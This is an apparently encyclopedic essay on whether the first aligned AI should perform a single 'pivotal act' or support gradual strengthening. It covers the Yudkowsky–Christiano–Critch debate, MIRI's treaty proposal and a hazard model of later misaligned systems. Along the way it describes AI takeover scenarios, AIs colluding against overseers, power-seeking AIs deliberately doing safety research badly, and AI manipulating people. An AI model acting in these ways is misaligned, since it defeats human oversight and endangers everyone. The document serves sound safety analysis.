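# One decisive act or gradual strengthening: how to judge the dispute over what a first aligned AI should be used for

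## The two strategies and where they part

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. An aligned AI reliably tries to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person, company or state it serves. It need not share humanity's values, and an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant still counts as aligned. A misaligned AI pursues something its principal never intended. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but if the system were far more capable than any human, people could permanently lose control of their future because nobody would be able to correct the error.

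Suppose the first very powerful AI is aligned. Other companies and states still have chips, data and engineers, so they will soon build comparable systems, and one of those systems may be unaligned. According to a forum post from August 2023, *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, "we're only safe if no-one, ever, can build an unaligned powerful AI". Both sides accept that a later developer could undo the first one's success, but they disagree about what the first developer should do with its aligned AI in the meantime.

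One camp wants a pivotal act, a single deliberate action, made possible by a powerful AI, that by itself prevents later AI systems from destroying the world. The other camp hopes for gradual strengthening, in which many actors separately improve alignment research, computer security, public evidence of the danger, and the institutions that have to respond to it. On this view, these improvements make the world steadily harder to attack, so no single act has to save it.

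### Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act

The idea of the pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. According to the 2022 forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, he reserved the term for actions that make a large positive difference "a billion years later" and warned readers not to use it more broadly. A useful advance in mathematics does not qualify, because the world would still face the same danger.

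MIRI (2017) set out an early version of the strategy in a fundraising update, reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. It argued that humanity should not settle its long-term future in a hurry and so needs a stable period in which to think. First, someone has to end the "acute risk period", the years in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe at any time. That requires some new technology, and MIRI thought an AI was the most likely way to develop it soon enough. It therefore proposed a "minimal aligned AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities or better, and "minimal" meant that the system should have only the capabilities the job required, because each further capability makes alignment harder. MIRI intended the act of ending the risk period to give humanity time to think, and did not expect it to settle what humanity should do afterwards.

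Yudkowsky put the argument more starkly in September 2021, in an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The published exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky contains these steps:

1. AGI becomes possible, and its developers can then scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels.
2. For a while only a very few actors have it, and they can choose not to scale it that far. Yudkowsky put this period at three months to two years, and that was the best case, with many social difficulties already out of the way.
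3. After that, too many actors have AGI code that will destroy the world if someone turns its intelligence up.
4. So somebody has to use the interval to perform a feat that keeps the world from ending in "3 months or 2 years".
5. The feat requires a powerful AI. If people could manage it unaided they could go and do it now, and Yudkowsky knew of no such act.
6. Developers should therefore look for the least dangerous, most easily aligned use of an AGI that is still strong enough to "flip the gameboard", and align the system well enough to do that without killing everybody.

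The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Restraint by the first developers does not restrain the sixth or the tenth, so if a well-behaved AI only sits in its data center or cures diseases, a later developer could still build a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky's example of a sufficient act was to build self-replicating nanosystems, machines on the scale of molecules, and have them melt every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI. By 2022 the wording had become "burn all GPUs". Yudkowsky has said that this is not a plan. In the 2021 conversation he called it needlessly hard to align, because the nanosystems would have to cope with a complicated open world, and said he had a different act in mind, which he did not name. The example illustrates both how much power a sufficient act would require and the political problem it would face. Yudkowsky believed that every sufficient act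 lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will seriously discuss. He also made the separate claim that no weak act would be sufficient.

Ngo suggested a milder pivotal act, which was simply to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would take a more dangerous AI than the nanosystems would, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought that anyone who could do that safely should do an easier pivotal act first. Ngo said this looked like a crux for him, a point on which his wider view depended. Much of the later disagreement involves the same point.

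### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided and named three ways aligned AI systems can reduce the danger without one.

Aligned AI systems can advance alignment research, giving the builders of the next system better methods. Christiano expected AI to help in small ways, by generating ideas, finding problems in them and proposing fixes, well before it could double the pace of AI research. Aligned systems can also demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, which matters if disbelief in the risk is the main obstacle to caution. And they can consume what Christiano called "free energy", the unclaimed resources and opportunities that a misaligned AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. If aligned systems already do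 the profitable work and hold the money and influence that come with it, a hostile newcomer has less left to exploit.

No single step has to be decisive. Christiano also said that searching for decisive steps is harmful because it produces unrealistic stories about the future and an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do. He acknowledged that he stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so the 2022 text only sketches the three channels. He did not estimate how much each would contribute or how soon.

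Christiano also objected to the power that many of the acts Yudkowsky discussed would give an AI company. The company would obtain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to overcome all opposition, and then use it for something comparatively limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But the same power would let the company dictate a new world order, and Christiano thought existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how hard a covert takeover would be and how forcefully governments would respond. Anyone who prefers this route to ordinary policy work must be extremely confident that policy work will fail. Christiano conceded that a political restriction on powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he still gave it better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival.

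In a March 2025 essay on using AI labor to make AI safer, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that the necessary improvements could come from a very large number of actions by a very large number of agents, none of them dramatic on its own. He called this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and credited the point to Christiano. Carlsmith's list of improvements is longer and more concrete than Christiano's. It includes software that AI has formally verified as secure, monitoring for rogue AI activity, tools that detect manipulation, faster vaccines and diagnostics, better forecasts of risk, and help with negotiating and verifying agreements to hold back. He was less enthusiastic than Christiano about free energy, and doubted that it was the best focus for safety efforts.

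It is hard to dispute that many small steps can add up to a pivotal act, but they might not do so in time. Carlsmith listed this among his own worries, along with the possibility that the people in charge would never devote enough resources to the work.

### Critch's pivotal process

The AI researcher Andrew Critch is closer to Yudkowsky's view than Christiano is. Critch agrees that humanity is on a dangerous path and needs a large change of course, but he objects to relying on a single person, institution or AI system to make the whole change.

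In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), Critch criticized an argument he had heard from dozens of people. It starts from the claim that AGI could cause extinction. The next step is that if the first group to build AGI safely allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted the first two steps, except that he changed "the group allows" to "the world allows", which makes room for people outside the group to help stop unsafe projects. He argued that a company on the way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and can show them to neutral and influential outsiders who had not believed such things possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, whereas a company known to be planning sabotage would frighten its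 rivals into racing. Critch thought humanity should have the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI leaked onto the internet, but he did not want AI companies to be the ones planning to build those means.

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) called the alternative a pivotal process, which reaches the same kind of safe outcome through many institutions. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a distributed network of emitters stands ready to use a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with one designing the emitters and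 others installing them in their own territory. Critch argued that a pivotal process is safer, because the world changes piece by piece, and easier, because nobody causes alarm by trying to remake the world alone. He did not predict that the necessary coordination would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking what "way more secure" means, who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such measures are frightening, and a proposal can easily sound less frightening when its author leaves the details vague. Another commenter said that, as far as they knew, a non-nuclear pulse weapon still needs a chemical warhead, so a false alarm would amount to launching a missile, conceivably at a building in China or Russia.

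Critch had asked his readers to assume that the immune system would work, so that he could discuss who should build it. Yudkowsky's questions therefore don't refute his main claim, that many institutions acting with consent may well be safer than one acting without it, though they do weaken his example. A network that can destroy any computer on suspicion requires much the same surveillance and willingness to use force whether one company or forty governments run it. Critch's proposal changes who holds the power and by what right, but it is much less clear that it reduces the amount of power involved. Christiano's three channels, by contrast, do not require anybody to shut down anybody else's machines.

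### What both sides accept

The quarrel can give the impression that one side takes the danger seriously and the other does not. Christiano opened his reply with a long list of agreements with Yudkowsky, and they are not polite generalities:

- Powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and this is much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies.
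- Such systems could exist soon, and there may be no strong consensus about the danger until they already pose a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year.
- Even with a consensus, governments and the wider world may respond in a totally unproductive way. Christiano had put the chance of humanity rising to the challenge at about even in 2019, and the experience of COVID lowered it.
- A catastrophe could look like an abrupt coup by AI systems, with little opportunity to resist.
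- The step from AI with a large impact on the world to an unrecognizably transformed world will probably take years, not decades, and there is a real chance that it takes months.
- Persuading everyone not to build powerful AI is a hard policy problem, of a kind that states have often failed to solve even when the stakes were plain.

The fifth item changes what "gradual" can mean. Gradual strengthening takes many steps, but nobody in this dispute promises that there will be decades to take them.

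Yudkowsky holds that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, since a failure at that level of capability would leave no one to try again. Christiano accepts this but rejects a conclusion he thinks Yudkowsky often suggests follows from it, that nobody can learn anything useful about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

### A third position: an international halt

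Both strategies begin with an aligned AI. MIRI, where the idea of a pivotal act originated, no longer expects anyone to have an aligned AI in time. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that until recently it had placed much more hope in a solution to the spread of AGI that relied on aligned AI, because an international ban was so obviously difficult. It changed its mind because its hope of a timely technical solution had fallen further, and because the public and policymakers had proved more receptive to warnings than it expected. It now put its main effort into policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It judged these efforts very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

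Barnett and Scher (2025) worked the position out for MIRI's governance team in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four possible futures. In the one they favor, states first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict AI development, and later use it for a halt that could last decades. In another, which they call the US National Project, the American government races to advanced AI, turns its lead into a decisive advantage and takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. This future most resembles a pivotal act, and they consider it unacceptably dangerous. They also list drawbacks of the future they favor, including that it is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy".

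In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities. The United States and China would sign first and other states would join. Under the terms described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and would monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about half a million dollars of hardware in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. Certain kinds of research would also stop, because better algorithms let a developer do more with fewer chips. Signatories could use sanctions against a state or group that tried to build superintelligence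 anyway and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares also call both monitoring and enforcement necessary in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

So MIRI has kept the aim of the pivotal act but changed the means. Both plans target chips. In the 2021 thought experiment an AI melts them, while under the draft treaty inspectors count them and governments attack a data center only as a last resort. The actor is now a coalition of states with a public legal mandate, which is closer to what Critch had asked for, and the route is the political one that Christiano had called the better bet in 2022.

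The halt also shares some aims with gradual strengthening. According to the summary, the time gained should go into stronger global coordination, resilience in critical infrastructure, and research on the safe design of superhuman minds. Carlsmith thinks AI labor should improve, among other things, the ability to hold back AI development, though he would place a large burden of proof on any strategy that relies on restraint alone. Someone can consistently want both a halt and gradual strengthening, but the two sides disagree about the order. MIRI wants to stop first, while Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up now on using frontier AI for the work.

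The halt is still a proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the draft treaty in conference proceedings in July 2026. They believed it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but wrote that the political will to do so did not yet exist. A month earlier, in *Announcing* (2026), MIRI had asked readers to press their political representatives for a halt. It also quoted a statement in which the AI company Anthropic favored keeping open the option to slow frontier development or halt it temporarily, which is much less than a treaty. Even a successful halt would only postpone the choice between the two strategies. The choice would return when the agreement lapsed or its members let somebody build the first aligned superintelligence.

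### The questions in dispute

Why do people who share so many premises end up so far apart? A participant in the discussion under the 2023 post on AI regulation offered a diagnosis. Belief in pivotal acts, he or she suggested, stems from the view that AI will be able to carry out such an act long before anyone can trust it to drive an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the industrial expansion that would follow. Someone who expects trustworthy AI earlier can picture a large civilization, equipped with aligned systems, that discovers new dangers before any small group does and bans them from a position of strength. That is a disagreement about timing and relative power, and it breaks down into questions that one can examine separately:

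1. How powerful does an AI have to be to carry out a sufficient pivotal act, and how powerful to make gradual strengthening work?
2. After the first aligned system exists, how fast will AI go from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them?
3. How many months ahead will the leading developer be, and what can it do with that lead?
4. Will later developers be able and willing to repeat the first one's success at alignment?
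5. When a misaligned system does appear, will it be weaker than the aligned systems already in place?
6. If attackers and defenders have equal resources and equal skill, which of them tends to win?
7. Will governments, companies and other institutions actually use aligned AI to strengthen their defenses?
8. If many aligned AIs serve rival principals, will those principals stay at peace?

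## A simple model for comparing the two strategies

Answering one of these questions rarely settles the choice, because some answers strengthen the case for both strategies. A long lead, for example, gives the first developer time to finish a pivotal act and gives everyone else time to strengthen their defenses. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* agreed with Critch's arguments up to a point, but had not yet seen the "actual math" of how all the arguments balance.

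The model below is this reference's own illustration. Nobody in the dispute has proposed or endorsed it, and its starting numbers are round figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates. Formal arguments on this subject deserve some suspicion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which sets out the pessimistic case as numbered premises, warns that people hold that view because of many separate lines of evidence rather than a crisp deduction. A formula can still show how much each disagreement affects the result.

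### The danger from later developers

In this model, t is the number of years since the first aligned system came into existence. For the first L years, called the lead, nobody else can build a comparable system. After that, later developers make n attempts a year, and each attempt produces a misaligned system with probability m. Each misaligned system then "wins" with probability v, meaning that it takes irreversible control of the world despite resistance from the incumbents (the aligned systems and their principals already in place).

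Advocates of gradual strengthening expect v to fall. The simplest way to write this is v = v₀ × exp(−t/H), where v₀ is the value at the start and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. H is the hardening time, the number of years v takes to drop to about 37% of what it was. If H is two years, v halves roughly every 17 months.

The chance that no later system ever wins follows in three steps:

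1. At time t, developers produce on average n × m misaligned systems a year, and a fraction v of them would win. The danger at that moment is therefore n × m × v₀ × exp(−t/H) per year. This is a hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe now, given that none has happened yet.
2. The hazard begins when the lead runs out and continues indefinitely. Adding it up from t = L onward gives the cumulative hazard, X = n × m × v₀ × H × exp(−L/H).
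3. Over a very short interval, the chance of escaping is one minus a tiny hazard, which is almost exactly exp(−hazard). To escape throughout, the world has to escape in every interval, so the chances multiply and the exponents add. The chance that no later system ever wins is exp(−X).

For the base case, take two attempts a year (n = 2), a one-in-five chance that each goes wrong (m = 0.2), even odds at the start that a misaligned system wins (v₀ = 0.5), a hardening time of two years (H = 2) and a lead of six months (L = 0.5). Then n × m × v₀ is 0.2 a year. Multiplying by H gives 0.4, and adjusting for the lead multiplies that by exp(−0.25), or about 0.78. X is therefore about 0.31, and the chance of survival is exp(−0.31), or about 73%.

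Most of the danger comes in the first two years after the lead runs out, which contain 63% of the cumulative hazard. The chance that some system wins in the first year is nearly 12%. The formula is exact if attempts arrive at random moments. If the first attempt arrives as soon as the lead ends and another follows every six months, the chance of survival drops to about 70%, a difference too small to matter given the uncertainty in the inputs.

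Other models of AI risk have the same form. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, stronger AI and safety research. The total hazard determines the probability of catastrophe, and each fixed amount of safety knowledge halves the hazard. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36, which would correspond to an H of about one year. Both works are about the danger from the leading developer's own models, so that number doesn't automatically apply to defenses against someone else's models. Gan also notes that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes, and nobody has measured H either.

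### Why the danger has to keep shrinking

Suppose v never falls. In the base case, the hazard after the lead then stays at 0.2 a year, which gives the world an 82% chance of getting through any given year, a 14% chance of getting through ten years and less than a 2% chance of getting through twenty. Making the world ten times safer and then stopping there only slows this decline, leaving a 14% chance of getting through a century.

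Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer and cryptographer, made this argument about deterrence in *Nuclear War*, comparing the daily risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette. Someone who plays every day with a 600-chambered revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone with six chambers, but will still die from playing. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied similar arithmetic to engineered pathogens. If E people can each end civilization, each with probability P per year, the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos found roughly 180,000 authors with at least five papers on genetic techniques. If all of them had the means to end civilization, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of doing so, the median survival time would be about 39 years.

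The same intuition motivates the pivotal act. According to the forum post *the thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff*, most people in its community would have found it obvious that if many groups deploy AGI, at least one will destroy the world.

A pivotal act is necessary only if the danger per year stays high. If the danger shrinks quickly enough, the total risk can stay small even over unlimited time. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of the previous year's, the total for all time is only 5%. This is the same kind of sum as X, with a hardening time of about four and a half years.

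A hazard can fall every year and still fail this test. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard is finite. In one of its examples, improving safety measures multiply the hazard at time t by 1/(1+t)², while advancing technology multiplies it by (1+t)ᵏ. The total is finite if k is less than 1. If k is 1.5, the hazard declines forever, but the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually. That can take a long time, though. With a yearly hazard of 0.2/(1+t), the chance of surviving the first century is about 40%, and the chance of surviving a million years is about 6%. Someone who cares mainly about the next hundred years can worry less about whether the total is finite and more about how large the hazard is in the first decade.

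The calculation uses only the product n × m × v, so a strategy can shrink that product by lowering any of the three factors. The channels Christiano described in 2022 affect different factors. Better alignment research lowers m, convincing demonstrations of danger could lower both m and n, and using up free energy lowers v. A pivotal act brings n, or at least the number of attempts that could matter, close to zero in one step, and MIRI's proposed halt tries to do so by treaty.

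Growth in the number of attempts can also cancel out a fall in v. With H at two years, v falls by 39% a year, but the hazard would still rise if the number of attempts grew by more than 65% a year. Gradual strengthening therefore requires defenses to improve faster than the ability to build dangerous AI spreads.

### The pivotal act's side of the comparison

For the pivotal act to succeed, an AI strong enough for the act has to be aligned, which happens with probability a, and the act then has to work, which happens with probability s. In the model, the strategy's chance of success is a × s if the developer can finish within the lead, L, and zero otherwise.

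The decisive act can fail even with a perfectly aligned AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a slow takeoff in which the AI has no nanotechnology to melt chips. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking their software and then watch the world for new ones. The attempt might fail or escalate into nuclear war.

Gradual strengthening also needs an aligned AI to begin with, but a weaker one will do. Call the probability that this weaker system is aligned b. If alignment gets harder as capability increases, b is at least as large as a. The comparison is then:

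**a × s against b × exp(−X)**

If a and b are equal, the pivotal act is better only when s is greater than exp(−X), which in the base case means it needs more than a 73% chance of working. The required chance rises with the ratio of b to a. Once the weaker system is about 37% more likely to be aligned than the stronger one, even an act that was certain to work would be the worse choice. Much of the dispute is about whether X is small or infinite. If it is infinite, exp(−X) is zero and any pivotal act with some chance of success is better than none.

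The two strategies also expose the world to risk at different times. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes "transition risks", which the world faces once, from "state risks", which it faces for as long as a situation lasts. A pivotal act concentrates the danger in one transition. Under gradual strengthening, the world faces a state risk while people try to reduce it, and reducing it early is worth more than reducing it by the same amount later.

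The table lists the quantities and the sections that supply them.

| Quantity | Meaning | Base case | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Chance that an AI strong enough for a pivotal act is aligned | Open | How powerful an AI each strategy needs |
| b | Chance that an AI strong enough for gradual strengthening is aligned | Open | How powerful an AI each strategy needs |
| s | Chance that the act works | Open | How powerful an AI each strategy needs |
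| L | Lead, in years | 0.5 | How long the leader's advantage lasts and what it is worth |
| n | Later attempts per year | 2 | How long the leader's advantage lasts and what it is worth |
| m | Chance that an attempt produces a misaligned system | 0.2 | Whether other developers would repeat the alignment success |
| v₀ | Chance, at the start, that a misaligned system wins | 0.5 | Whether later misaligned systems would be weaker than aligned incumbents; Whether attack beats defense |
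| H | Hardening time, in years | 2 | Whether institutions would use aligned AI to strengthen defenses |

The model has no separate symbol for takeoff speed. Takeoff speed affects how much a lead of a few months is worth, so it affects s, v₀ and H. A separate section covers how fast AI would improve after the first aligned system.

### Where the model goes wrong

Attempts are not independent. Later developers will probably copy one another's methods, so their systems may nearly all be aligned or nearly all share a flaw. Suppose m is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 for all of them. The average is still 0.2, but the chance of survival in the base case rises from 73% to about 77%, because all the failures occur in the cases where m is 0.4. The effect is much larger when the danger might never stop accumulating. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that v falls as in the base case, and that otherwise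 it never falls. The chance of long-run survival is then a third of 73%, or about 24%, whereas averaging the two hazards first would give zero. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore limit their version of the argument, in *AI Survival Stories*, to small risks that are not perfectly correlated.

The formula also leaves out how one attempt can change the odds of the next. The Strategist compares human conflict to loaded dice, and observes that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. A misaligned AI that tried to seize power and failed might frighten governments into acting, which would lower n and m for years. Cappelen and colleagues' article proposes "accident leveraging", which means using accidents and near accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous research.

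The model also treats winning as all or nothing, but a system might kill millions of people without taking control, or take control of just one country. And the model settles each attempt as soon as it occurs, but a system might behave well for years before turning on its principal. Gan's model handles this delay better because it includes a hazard for every month that a system stays in use.

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that v declines smoothly. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety and danger to grow at uneven rates, so a new capability will sometimes arrive before anyone has a defense against it. A few such periods could contribute more to X than all the years between them.

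The quantities also affect one another. If a planned pivotal act sets off the race that Critch warned of in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, L will shrink and m will probably rise, because frightened developers have less patience for safety work. And s tends to rise and fall with v₀. As a commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out, if whoever attacks first is likely to win, a pivotal act should be feasible too. It is therefore inconsistent to assume that the first aligned AI could easily subdue the world but that a later, misaligned one would have no chance, unless something has changed in between, and supporters of gradual strengthening have to say what.

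The term b conceals a further difficulty, which is that the incumbents cannot stay at the level of the first aligned system while everyone else moves on. *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* follows an imaginary company with an early lead in transformative AI through several rounds in which aligned systems help to build stronger aligned systems. Each level of capability would probably bring its own alignment problem, so there would be no single moment at which alignment is solved. If one of the later rounds fails, the advantage of having started with a weak system disappears. The essay also treats drastic measures as a fallback for when milder ones are not working, so a developer need not commit to one strategy at the outset. A pivotal act that failed harmlessly would likewise leave gradual strengthening available, and a × s would then be too pessimistic.

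Finally, X counts only misaligned systems, so it leaves out an AI that faithfully serves a murderous principal, although the result could be just as bad. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* treats this as the main danger, because the most vicious principal would hesitate least to strike first. It says that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments could coexist for a while, "but not indefinitely". This is the accumulation argument with war in place of misalignment, and the section on whether many aligned AIs serving rivals stay at peace discusses it.

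## How powerful an AI each strategy needs

The choice between a × s and b × exp(−X) depends heavily on the gap between a, the chance of aligning an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, and b, the chance of aligning one strong enough for gradual strengthening. Christiano thinks fairly weak systems can do much of the protective work, which would put b well above a. Yudkowsky thinks an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to protect anybody.

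### The case against weak acts

In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal weak act". Such an act would have to meet three conditions at once. The AI must be "passively safe", meaning too weak to do terrible harm even if it is misaligned. Its work must be enough to stop every other AI from destroying the world a year later. Finally, people must be unable to do the same thing today without the AI.

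Yudkowsky reasons from the third condition. Rival developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. Stopping them therefore takes plans that those people could not have devised, and an AI that can devise such plans is too powerful for weakness to keep it safe. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. An AI as weak as a sponge would be perfectly safe but would prevent nothing. He considered the power needed to burn all GPUs only a "mild overestimate" of what a sufficient act requires.

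His standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to meet even that standard, so he believes *a* is very small.

The second condition, however, requires one use of AI to be enough. Without that condition, a thousand uses could be enough together even if each fell short alone. Yudkowsky might ask why people have not already done these things if they are within human ability. Often the obstacle is the amount of work. For example, engineers know how to prove that a program is free of certain flaws, but doing so for most of the world's software would take far more hours than they have. A million copies of an AI no cleverer than those engineers could do much more of this work.

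Yudkowsky's inference therefore doesn't prove that weak AI cannot protect the world, though his conclusion could still be true. Rivals would have the same cheap AI labor, and the improvements might not accumulate fast enough. He also told Ngo in 2021 that alignment research, the most obvious use proposed for weak AI, would require a more dangerous AI than the nanosystems would.

### Usefulness before danger

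Christiano disagrees most sharply on that last point. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will become before it is catastrophically dangerous. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and the training selects against systems that do less than they can. So before any AI can design molecular machines, an earlier one will have done something slightly less impressive. AI systems are also fast and cheap, so Christiano expects them to transform the world well before they understand most of it better than people do. He originally added that they would make human contributions to alignment obsolete by then, but later retracted this.

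An AI might still become able to manipulate people at the same time as it becomes useful for research, which would make it dangerous to work with. Christiano thought either ability could come first in a mind with humanlike strengths and weaknesses. But he thought superhuman research ability was likely to come first because developers can train AI mainly for research, build research tools and have many AI systems work together.

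Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how an AI could practice for such tasks. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI can't learn to burn all GPUs by trying and failing a thousand times, so it would have to learn on safe exercises and then perform the dangerous task correctly the first time. Christiano expects early systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. His answer suits gradual strengthening better than a pivotal act, because much of the work of strengthening consists of small tasks, and a failure in one of them is usually survivable.

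Christiano conceded that useful AI would not eliminate the alignment problem, and asked why AI systems would solve it if humans cannot. But he claims that AI speeds up alignment research along with everything else, so safety need not fall behind when AI research accelerates rapidly.

### Can people check what they could not have invented?

A new alignment method helps only if somebody can tell that it works. Christiano argued that in virtually every field of research and development, checking a proposal is much easier than inventing it. If so, people could get good research from an AI whose motives they do not fully trust, by keeping only the work that passes inspection.

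Yudkowsky denies that people could make a pivotal act safe by inspecting the AI's plan. If they could not have devised the plan themselves, it relies on facts about the world that they do not know, so they cannot work out everything it will do. In his example, someone in the thirteenth century could study the correct design of an air conditioner in advance and still not understand why the air comes out cold. He adds that if people can fully foresee an AI's actions in a field, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field.

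Each is right about a different kind of checking. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how to find it, and an engineer can test whether a patch closes a security hole. Those skills don't help much in predicting what a million self-replicating machines will do after someone releases them. A pivotal act mostly requires checking predictions like that, which is a reason to expect a to be low. Gradual strengthening requires a good deal of the first kind of checking, but some of its most important questions are also hard to check. Someone eventually has to judge whether a method that worked on today's AI will work on a stronger one, and they can't settle that by inspecting the method.

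Christiano's remedy is to train AI systems to find faults in one another's proposals, so that people need only judge the objections. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate against their overseers. Christiano replied that the scheme does not depend on what the systems want, because developers can keep searching until they find one that raises compelling objections. That works only if people can recognize a compelling objection.

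### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Christiano hopes for, and Yudkowsky doubts, a range of capability that Carlsmith calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI systems in this range are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to do that work, but they cannot disempower humanity given the precautions in force. This condition concerns what the systems can do, whatever their motives, so a misaligned AI could meet it and still be useful.

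Carlsmith describes a strategy with five steps:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it with better precautions.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Learn to elicit the AI systems' useful abilities.
4. Do a great deal of safety work with them.
5. Hope that things are a lot better afterwards.

The second step requires developers to hold back. Carlsmith thinks a pause achieves more inside the sweet spot than before it, because AI can do safety work during it. But he thinks people are right to distrust a developer who races ahead and promises to stop at the last moment. AI labor can widen the sweet spot by improving the precautions. The sweet spot may also vary with the kind of work. For instance, an AI might be able to help negotiate agreements before it can do much alignment research.

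He is not confident that the sweet spot exists. An AI that can radically improve safety may already be able to take over, whatever the precautions. Or the sweet spot may be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it, depending on how fast AI is improving at the time. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises a related problem, that it is difficult to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet significantly more competent than humans.

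Even in a wide sweet spot, people might fail to get the work they need. They may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and an AI that wants power has a reason to do safety research badly while doing other work well. Carlsmith also worries that AI will be able to automate the rest of AI research long before it can do safety research, in which case it would speed up the danger before it could help reduce it.

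He calls the range beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them not to. A developer planning a pivotal act enters this zone deliberately. A developer pursuing gradual strengthening probably has to enter it eventually, unless everyone stops building stronger systems, but can use the time beforehand to develop better methods.

### What AI has done for alignment research

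By 2026 researchers could test part of this directly. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that, with little human help, reduced several faults in language models, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Claudini* (2026) reported that automated research had produced state-of-the-art algorithms for attacking language models.

In a more ambitious experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. This problem stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong student would get 80% if trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 75% with only the teacher's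 help, it has recovered three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of judging which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. The nine agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another method worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the authors applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected their own implementation was at fault, but also noted that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models at hand.

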